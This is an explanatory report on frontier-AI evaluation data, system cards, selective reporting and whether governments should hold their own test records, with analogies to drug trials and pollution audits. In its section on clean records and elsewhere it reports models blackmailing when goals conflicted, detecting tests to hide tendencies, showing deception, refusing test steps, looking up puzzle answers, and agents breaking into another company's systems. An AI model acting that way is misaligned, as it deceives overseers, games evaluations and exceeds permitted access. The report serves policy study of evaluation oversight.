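# Should governments hold their own evaluation data on frontier AI, or rely on what developers publish?

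## What is evaluation data, and who holds it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer is the company that trains it and usually sells access to it. The main developers in the United States are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Developers put their models through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards can stop it. Some evaluations measure how useful a model is in fields such as programming or medicine. Others measure how dangerous it is, such as whether it could guide a beginner through making a known weapon or break into a computer network on its own.

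Developers usually publish a system card with a new model. This report describes the tests and the model's safeguards, which are measures that stop it from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals and filters. Most of what the public knows about the strongest models comes from results that developers chose to release this way. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a single model, and the company ran most of the evaluations itself.

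Evaluation data is the full record behind each score, including the tasks, the settings, the model version, transcripts of what the model did, the individual scores and the failed runs. Whoever ran the test usually keeps this record, which for most tests means the developer. People disagree about whether governments should accept that.

Three public bodies matter most here. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a government testing body. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing centre in the Commerce Department that became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Both test models by agreement with the developers. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models and has legal powers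 to demand information. Third-party auditors, such as METR and Apollo Research, are private or non-profit bodies that check a developer's claims and belong to neither the developer nor the state.

### From 400 attempts to one number

Suppose a developer wants to know how well its new model can hack. Its staff choose 40 "capture the flag" tasks, puzzles in which the model must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden string of text. The model tries each puzzle ten times, for a total of 400 attempts. The developer and its results are invented, but Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a real test with this design in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, using 40 professional-level puzzles from four hacking competitions.

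The choice of tasks affects what an evaluation can show. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that a model's performance can vary greatly from one kind of hacking to another, so a low score in one kind does not rule out that the model could help with others. The invented system card gives the 40 tasks a name and a sentence of description, so a reader cannot see which kinds of hacking they leave out.

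Next the staff choose which version of the model to test. Developers save "snapshots" during training, and some also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Anthropic measured hacking ability on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. Ordinary customers get Fable 5.1, which blocks much hacking work and on most interfaces passes suspect requests to an older, weaker model. Anthropic explains this in the card, and the unprotected version is the right one to measure for judging risk. But a reader who sees only the score, in a news story for example, will probably assume it describes the product on sale. The invented developer also tests with safeguards off, on a snapshot from two weeks before training ended, but its card doesn't mention the two-week gap.

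The next step is elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. The staff begin with a bare instruction and a small budget, and on some practice tasks the model succeeds about a third of the time. They reword the instruction, add software tools and let the model work for longer, and the rate rises to nearly 60%. An outsider who sees these early trials can tell whether performance was still rising when the staff stopped, which the final score doesn't show. In one of Anthropic's real tests, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the model completed an average of 11.80 of the 16 steps towards a full attack. When the testing software prompted it to continue each time it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61.

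In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to tune their settings on one set of tasks, take the final score from another, and record which settings they tried and discarded, and why. Public reporting falls far short of that. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models in *Evaluation Cards*. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) and scoring rule, the public record lacked at least one setting that a second tester would need to repeat the test. The missing setting was usually a basic one, such as the limit on the length of the model's answer. The collection draws heavily on leaderboards and covers many minor models, so the figure reflects AI testing in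 general more than the system cards of frontier developers.

Each of the 400 attempts leaves a transcript. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides such a record into what the model received, what it did at each step, what it submitted, and what the grader decided. Dubois and colleagues allowed 2.5 million tokens (the word-fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt, so 400 attempts at the limit would come to a billion. That is too much to read in full, so evaluators read a sample and use software, often another AI model, to search the rest.

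Scoring turns each transcript into a pass or a fail. The invented model passes 232 times and fails 168 times. The transcripts show that it refused to continue in 40 of the failures, so those attempts reveal little about its skill. In 12 of the passes, it found the answer on a website. Both problems have occurred in real evaluations. Dubois and colleagues investigated an unexpectedly low score and found that the model had declined key steps as "too dangerous", in wording so varied that a keyword search missed many of the refusals. Kirgis and colleagues list cases of models that looked up the answers to hacking puzzles in blogs. They also cite a scoring bug that made one Claude model look 16% worse than it was on a set of tasks from METR.

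Finally, somebody has to turn 400 passes and fails into a figure. The same record supports several.

| What the developer counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Passes among all attempts | 232 of 400 (58%) |
| Passes, leaving out the 40 refusals | 232 of 360 (64%) |
| Passes, striking out the 12 looked-up answers | 220 of 400 (55%) |
| Tasks with at least one pass in ten attempts | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Tasks with ten passes in ten attempts | 12 of 40 (30%) |

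Each of these is defensible, because an attacker who can try again cares about the 85%, while a security firm that wants a dependable tool cares about the 30%. Real reports mix the methods too. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, gives an average success rate of 59% for one set of hacking tasks, and for another the number of challenges the model solved at least once, 20 of 22. The invented card reports 58% with no margin of error. With only 40 tasks, the margin is ten points or more either way if the score is used to estimate how the model would do on hacking puzzles in general.

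A good system card keeps much more than this. Anthropic's runs past 200 pages. In a test on the Firefox browser, its staff gave the model five trials on each of 50 categories of crash, and the model built a working attack in 245 of the 250 trials, or 98.0%. The staff explain how they graded the attempts and that the test environment lacked some of the browser's normal defences. A specialist can reconstruct most of the test from this account, but would need the transcripts to find out whether all 245 attacks were sound or what went wrong in the other five trials.

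### Four ways for a government to find out

To find out how well a model can hack, a government can read what the developer publishes, obtain the underlying records, test the model itself, or commission someone else to test it.

Reading what developers publish costs little and requires no one's permission. But readers depend on what the developer chose to measure and publish, and can seldom compare it with results from another source. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, and that party was sometimes an outsider rather than the developer.

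With the records, officials could find the 40 refusals and the 12 looked-up answers themselves and recount the passes by whichever method suits their purpose. They would still be limited to the developer's tasks and settings, and the records could not make up for missing tests or weak elicitation.

A government that runs its own tests chooses the tasks and can draw on secret knowledge of real threats. Its testers may work on the public product, or they may do pre-deployment testing, which means testing by an outside body before release. The public product can be hard to evaluate. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 in 2026 because it refused some test prompts and passed others to a weaker model. Government testers therefore ask for more than the public product. CAISI said in May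 2026 that developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. The AI Security Institute listed among its needs a helpful-only version, a way to train the model further, and the results of the developer's own tests, which it uses to calibrate its tests. So a body that does its own testing still wants some of the developer's data. The institute estimates that a light automated round takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and that a thorough round with human experts can take several weeks for the testing alone.

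Commissioning an evaluation brings in skills that a ministry may lack. The government can pay a private tester or require the developer to hire an auditor. Much then depends on the contract. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that when developers give outside assessors access to non-public information, they usually negotiate the terms case by case and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

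Any of these arrangements can be voluntary or required by law. A developer may publish a system card because its customers expect one or because a statute requires it, and it may hand over transcripts voluntarily or under an order. Pre-deployment testing in the US is voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026) reported in May that all five major US developers take part, though CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Either side can withdraw from a voluntary agreement. A legal duty is harder to escape, but it may tempt a developer to provide only what the law specifies.

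### Holding data and publishing it

A government can hold evaluation data that the public never sees. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that the developers had not released. Later in the year it stopped publishing its reports, and in August members of Congress began to ask why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. The story contrasts this with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, analyses the results and shares them with the public. Officials may act on an unpublished report, but it doesn't directly help a hospital choosing a model or a researcher who doubts a system card.

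There are good reasons to keep some evaluation data secret. Once test questions circulate, developers may train on them, knowingly or not, which makes later scores less meaningful. Readers may learn how to carry out an attack from a transcript of a successful one, and the records also contain trade secrets. Testers also withhold data from developers. The AI Security Institute wants guarantees that a developer will not log the institute's tests, since the developer's computers would otherwise record the questions. A public body can publish scores and methods while keeping the tasks and transcripts private.

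### The two positions

Supporters of government-held evaluation data point first to developers' conflict of interest. A developer decides which dangers to test for, how thoroughly to test and what to publish, and it also makes money from releasing the model. The AI Security Institute argues that independent testers can check companies' claims and choose for themselves which risks to examine, and that government testers can draw on national security information. It also wants to repeat its tests over time so that governments can anticipate changes. System cards are poorly suited to this because their contents vary. Anthropic, for example, dropped one hacking benchmark from its card once scores were too high to distinguish between models. On this view, a government that relies only on system cards learns about a danger only if and when a company decides to describe it.

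The opposing view is that published results are enough as long as courts can punish false ones and outsiders can test doubtful ones. The developer knows its model best and can usually spend the most on elicitation. If it must pay for the harm its model does, it has a strong motive to find the faults first, and after an accident a court can order it to produce its records. Rivals, academics and customers also examine every released model at no cost to the taxpayer. A state laboratory would repeat much of this work, perhaps less well. CAISI receives $10 million a year and had no permanent head in November 2026, and the AI Security Institute itself judged the science too immature for any tester to certify a model as safe. The weaknesses of this view are that courts award damages only after the harm is done and that outsiders mostly test the public version of a model, which has safeguards.

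Not all developers argue that governments should rely on what companies publish. OpenAI, for example, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors deep access to non-public information and have them publish conclusions that the rest of the world can use. They do not want to rely on companies "grading their own homework", or to rely entirely on governments having the expertise, capacity and agility for the job.

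## How far can results published by developers be trusted?

Developers know how they trained a model, which settings suit it and where it tends to fail. Outsiders have to work this out for themselves and often get it wrong, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks and collects published results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, changing the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) can move GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. The developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on another benchmark differed by 23 points between two ways of connecting to the model. When Epoch AI tested open models through the companies that host them, some hosts cut answers short or rejected requests, and persistent faults counted as wrong answers. Anthropic found that a momentary spike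 in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. So when an outsider's score is lower than the developer's, the fault may lie in the outsider's test.

Developers can also test a model before anyone else has seen it, and act on what they find. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reportedly said that the model had shown more deception and had done poorly on alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Outside checks made only after release would have caught the problems later, if at all.

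Developers can also have more resources than government evaluators. When Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 so that they could find and fix flaws in their software, it committed up to $100 million in usage credits, ten times what CAISI receives in a year. Sensitive data is also easier to keep secret when fewer organisations hold it, because each extra copy of a transcript that shows how to attack a power grid gives thieves another chance to steal it.

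The last argument for relying on developers is that outsiders will catch them if they exaggerate. Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with the results of Epoch AI's own runs of the test. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

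The comparison is coarse, because a gap had to reach about four to six points to count as significant. Seven of the eight published scores came from developers, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average difference across the seven was only about one point. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in eight.

A bigger problem is that the threat of exposure discourages misreporting only on tests that outsiders can repeat. Anyone can run GPQA on a released model, but developers run many of their tests for dangerous abilities with private tasks and on versions of the model without safeguards. Governments most need to rely on the results of those tests, and a developer that slanted them would be much less likely to be caught.

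### Picking the best of ten

Published results can mislead even when nobody lies. A developer that reports a score it never obtained has made a misstatement, which a court can punish. Publishing only the most favorable of several real scores is selective reporting. A bug in the testing software is an honest error, and may hurt the developer as easily as help it. Outsiders can often find errors by repeating the test, but selective reporting is harder to detect because the evidence is in unpublished runs. Medicine has long known the same problem as publication bias.

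A small calculation shows how much selection can add. Suppose a model's true score on a benchmark is 70, and random variation moves each run up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points, so that about two runs in three land between 68 and 72. The developer runs the test ten times and publishes the highest score. If the variation follows a bell curve, the highest of ten runs lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value:

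70 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 73.1

The published score therefore overstates the model's performance by about 3 points, and the chance that the best of ten runs doesn't overstate it at all is one in 1,024. Picking the better of two runs adds about 1 point, and picking the best of 50 adds about 4.5. The developer can remove this bias by running the test once more and publishing that score, whatever it is. The expected result is then 70 again.

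If a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model and releases the one that scores highest, that variant's lead is due to chance and tends to disappear when the variants are tested again. When the variants differ in quality, part of the lead is real and remains in a second test.

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a ranking that developers advertise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed records of 2 million of these contests and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released Llama 4, while Google had tested ten over the first three months of 2025. Arena published scores only for models that became public, so the scores of the discarded variants stayed private.

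To test how much developers could gain from private testing, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the developer where many of them worked. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers had an interest in the outcome because Cohere competes on the site, and they disclosed that interest.

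Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks to zero as new visitors vote. It also objected that a simulation in the paper, which showed a far larger benefit, used an arbitrary amount of noise. The objection has merit, because Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points for twenty in another.

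Arena also objected that the gap between the identical copies was within the normal margin of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because picking the highest score favours variants whose error happened to be upward. The intervals around the two scores were roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that much error, the best of 27 equally good variants would on average score about 20 points too high. The error shrinks with more votes, which is how Arena arrives at a smaller figure.

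Meta reported its results selectively, which the site's rules allowed, and nobody showed that the score it reported was false. After the criticism, Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the site would mark the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Those votes amount to the second run in the calculation above. The researchers' main demand was to publish every score, including those of variants that developers drop, but Arena's plans did not include this.

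### A different model, or a bigger budget

Meta's results had a second problem. In 2025, the company acknowledged promoting benchmark scores for a version of its model that differed from the one available to developers. This is closer to a misstatement than picking the best variant is.

OpenAI's o3 is a less clear-cut case. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Rival models solved about 2%. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI tested it and found that it solved about 10%, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*.

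Several things had changed in between. In the December presentation, OpenAI's Mark Chen said the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model could use a great deal of computing power on each problem. TechCrunch noted, in a report carried by BusinessGhana, that OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said publicly that the company had since tuned the model to be cheaper and more generally useful. Epoch AI had also changed the set of problems.

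None of this shows that the 25% was false. OpenAI publicised its best score and mentioned the conditions, but a customer who expected 25% from the product got less than half of that. Outsiders could not work out how much of the gap came from the computing budget, the changed model or the new problems. The records of OpenAI's December runs would have answered much of that question. Later models have since overtaken o3, but the same difficulty would arise today with any score from an unreleased version.

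A developer that wants to advertise its model's mathematics has good reason to let it work for as long as possible. On a test of weapon-making, a high score may oblige the developer to add expensive safeguards or postpone the release, so it has a reason to stop improving the setup early. Both scores would be true, but the second could understate what the model can do. The effect of scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified gives an idea of how much a tester's choices can change a score, even with no intention to deceive. An outsider who couldn't see the early trials would find it hard to prove that the developer had stopped too soon.

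### Questions the model has seen before

Epoch AI kept the FrontierMath problems unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. But Fortune (2025) reported in January that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also owned the problems.

Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the connection and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know who was paying. Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it should have been more open with them and promised to improve. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on a separate set of problems still in development, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's ownership of the questions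 doesn't prove that it trained on them, but it meant that the public had to take the company's word, which a secret test was supposed to make unnecessary.

Training on similar questions can raise a score too. Singh and colleagues trained copies of a model on the same amount of data, but varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the style of the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena fairly pointed out that an AI judge marks ArenaHard, so the result is little evidence about its own ranking by human voters. The experiment still shows that a developer can double a benchmark score while barely improving the other abilities measured.

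### What a clean record proves

Developers often report that a safeguard held or that a model never did some harmful thing. How much this is worth depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a tester tries 300 times to get forbidden instructions out of a model and fails every time. If the safeguard really broke down once in every 100 attempts, the chance of seeing no failures would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

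or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, then, the test cannot rule out a failure rate of 1%. For a service that receives a million such requests, that could mean 10,000 failures. After only 30 clean attempts the true rate could still be almost 10%, and a tester who wanted to rule out one failure in a million would need about three million attempts. A reader who sees "no failures" without the number of attempts has learned very little.

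Missing tasks matter for the same reason. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and a smaller model, because of trouble with its test infrastructure. A model that solved 70% of the 477 might have scored anywhere from 67% to 71% on the full set. The omission looks like a practical problem rather than an attempt to mislead, and readers who know how many problems were left out can allow for it.

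The calculation with 300 attempts also assumes that the model responds to a test as it would to any other request, but models can sometimes tell the difference. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and could distinguish a test from real use. They point out that a model that hides a harmful tendency whenever it detects a test produces the same transcripts as a model without that tendency. Running more attempts would not distinguish the two, because each attempt is also a test.

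Test awareness limits some published results much more than others. If a model breaks into a practice network, it has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Seth and Sankarapu accept such tests as good evidence that an ability is present, and also consider them adequate for measuring bias. They object to claims that something is absent, such as that a model has no hidden aims. For those claims, they would add evidence from inside the model. In one study they cite, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. The method is young, and they say it cannot yet support such claims on its own. Test awareness affects a government tester as much as a developer if both see only the model's answers, so it is a reason to give testers deeper access, not simply to change who does the testing.

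### What developers leave out

Sometimes a developer publishes nothing, or publishes late. In spring 2025, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public about three weeks before releasing its model card (Google's term for a system card), saying the first version was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In the same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that this description was not fair and that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*).

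These were omissions, and at the time the developers had, at worst, mostly broken voluntary promises. Some jurisdictions have since changed the law. California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their policies for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. A developer that breaks its own policy can be fined up to $1 million.

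These policies, known as safety frameworks, help readers interpret a system card. Readers can't judge whether a hacking score is worrying unless somebody has decided beforehand what score would be too high and what the company would then do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

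All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, or promised that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development. Some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The percentages depend on a demanding standard, which a co-author of the study helped write. The study also scores companies' written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so the standard is not out of reach. And if a promise is too vague to have definite content, an outsider cannot show that the company broke it.

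Criticism has also come from inside OpenAI. David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports and oversaw them for 12 frontier-model launches, resigned and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, Robinson wrote that the company was failing "to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it rushed from launch to launch. The essay criticised OpenAI for releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. As evidence, it cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company.

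OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, as Mint reported in *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared supports the first claim.

Robinson knew better than almost anyone how OpenAI's system cards were produced, so it is significant that the passages quoted in the press concern haste and culture and include no accusation that the company published false results. A safety report can accurately describe what a hurried team had time to test, but its readers could not know what else the team would have tested with another month.

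The expertise behind these reports may also not last. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and given areas such as biology and hacking to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and said strong research leaders covered those areas, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The case for trusting developers rests partly on the skill of their internal testers, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a reorganisation has strengthened or weakened that expertise.

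### Checking the claims about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It considered the model too dangerous for general release. A frightening result can also be good publicity, and critics suspected the company of exaggerating the danger.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested the claim against all the public evidence its staff could find. They combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. It was about seven months ahead (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AISI, had also found a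 step up.

Part of the dispute came from a mix-up between versions of Mythos Preview. Some of the first comparisons used an early internal version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger, so the sceptics who relied on the early version's scores made an honest mistake in thinking the model was weaker than it was.

The public evidence supported one half of Anthropic's claim but did not settle the other half, about finding flaws. Once Mythos Preview was available, 21 notable organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But spending on the search had also surged, including Anthropic's credits, so nobody could tell how much of the rise was due to a better model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and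 raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI judged that the model was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but that earlier models had been very good too.

This is about as well as an outside check of a developer's claim can go without the developer's records, and it still depended heavily on developers. Epoch AI took many of the scores for OpenAI's models from OpenAI's own system cards. Some of the scores it combined were average success rates, while others counted tasks solved at least once in eight, 12 or 16 attempts. The security company XBOW supplied results from a private test, and Epoch AI could not confirm how the test worked. AISI had published how often Mythos Preview completed one of its simulated attacks but not the average progress, so Epoch AI had to leave that result out.

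ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws mentioned earlier, was one of the most informative tests. Epoch AI could download the full runs and recalculate the scores for every model except the April version of Mythos Preview, the model in dispute, for which it had only the averages on the benchmark's website.

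## How do other industries treat evidence produced by the firms they regulate?

In most regulated industries, the firms themselves produce most of the safety evidence. Drug companies run the trials of their own drugs, car makers certify their own cars, and banks calculate how much they could lose on their own loans. Cost is one reason. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that a late-stage clinical trial costs $35 million on average and that industry funds 70% of trials. So it is not unusual for AI developers to test their own models. Industries differ in who else sees the raw records, who can repeat the test, who picks the tester, and what happens to a firm that reports falsely.

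### When misreporting pays

A firm that cares only about money gains by misreporting whenever

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a false safety claim would let a developer release a model early and earn an extra $100 million, but being caught would cost it $600 million in fines, damages and lost customers. Misreporting then pays if the chance of detection is below one in six. If only outsiders repeating the published tests might detect the lie, and they have a 5% chance of doing so, the expected penalty is $30 million, leaving the developer with an expected gain of $70 million. To deter the lie by punishment alone, the government would have to raise the total penalty above $2 billion.

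Access to the raw records raises the chance of detection instead. Suppose a regulator picks one report in five at random and demands the full record behind it, and that a specialist who has the record spots a false claim nine times in ten. These inspections catch 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of false claims, which is already more than one in six. Together with the outsiders, the chance of detection is

1 − (0.82 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

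and the expected penalty rises to about 133, more than the gain. The regulator has read only a fifth of the records. An outsider's different score may only reflect different settings, but a false claim will usually conflict with the developer's own transcripts.

This works only if the records are complete. A firm willing to publish a false score might also delete the runs that contradict it, so inspectors need to know which runs took place. One solution is to make firms register each test before they start it.

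The inequality also shows when inspection won't deter a developer. Publishing only the best of ten true scores is usually legal, so there is no penalty and any gain makes it worthwhile, even if everyone finds out. A low cap on fines has a similar effect. If a developer stands to gain $10 million and risks a single fine of $1 million, the most California's SB-53 allows per violation, even certain detection won't deter it unless customers or courts add to the cost. (The EU's AI Act ties its fines to a company's worldwide turnover.) Penalties also do little to prevent false reports that come from haste or error, but inspectors with the records can still find them.

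### Seventy-four trials of antidepressants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company to register every trial it intends to use in support of a new drug, and to fix in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. The company then reports the results using those methods and submits the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves. The FDA therefore has records of trials that were never published in a journal, and researchers can use them to measure how far the published evidence differs from the full evidence.

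*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's verdict on each of 74 trials with what journals had published about it. The trials included 12,564 patients and tested 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive against the verdict | Not published |
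|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%. The FDA found them in 38 of 74, or 51%. In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's findings, the main outcome the company had named in advance showed no significant benefit. Nine of these articles left that outcome out, and two gave more prominence to an outcome with a better result.

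The drugs also looked stronger in print. Researchers express a drug's effect as the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. By that measure, the average effect was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, a 32% increase. The increase ranged from 11% to 69% across the 12 drugs. They still beat placebo on average in the full data. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them.

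Abstracts can mislead even when the article does not. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 trials, including these 74. Journals reported 15 of the negative trials as negative, but five of those articles had abstracts concluding that the treatment worked.

The FDA had the results of all 74 trials, so the gaps in the journals misled doctors and patients more than the regulator. For the eight older drugs, Turner and colleagues used paper copies of the FDA's reviews that others had obtained through freedom of information requests. A hospital that chooses an AI model based on system cards is in a similar position to the doctors, but no public body holds the equivalent of the FDA's files for every frontier model.

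The 32% figure does not measure how inflated AI scores are. The FDA could call a trial negative because the company had named one main outcome beforehand, and because psychiatrists had used the same depression scales for decades. AI developers seldom name one main outcome in advance, and they replace their benchmarks every year or two as models reach the top score. A register of AI evaluations would first have to define what counts as a test, since developers run thousands of small ones during training and nobody would want to register each one.

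Registration seems to have helped in medicine. Leading journals began to require it in 2005, and in 2007 Congress required companies to report results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials (47%), up from about a tenth for the older drugs, and the inflation of the average effect had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05. With only four drugs in the sample, one company can shift these results. Five of the eight negative trials that were missing or misreported concerned a single drug, vilazodone.

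### Who pays for the test

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50 of every 100 of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. There were too few data on harms to show whether the two groups differed.

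The reviewers also scored the studies on a standard checklist for bias. The sponsored studies scored as well as the others, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives the drug. The checklist did not detect whatever produced the favourable results. A checklist for system cards could fail in the same way if it covers only whether each published test was well run.

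Companies might sponsor better drugs, which would explain the pattern without bias, so Oostrom compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals under different funders. Wyeth, for example, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials of it against Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole data set, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial. Selective publication explains more of this difference than the way companies ran their trials. The trials were similar in length, dosage and patients, adding unpublished trials removed most of the difference, and the effect was smaller after journals began to require trials to be registered.

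A government can respond by changing who hires the tester. The best evidence on this comes from a two-year randomised experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict in other respects, since auditors needed fresh certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

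The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported a plant as within the limit in 29% of their readings. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but taking the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

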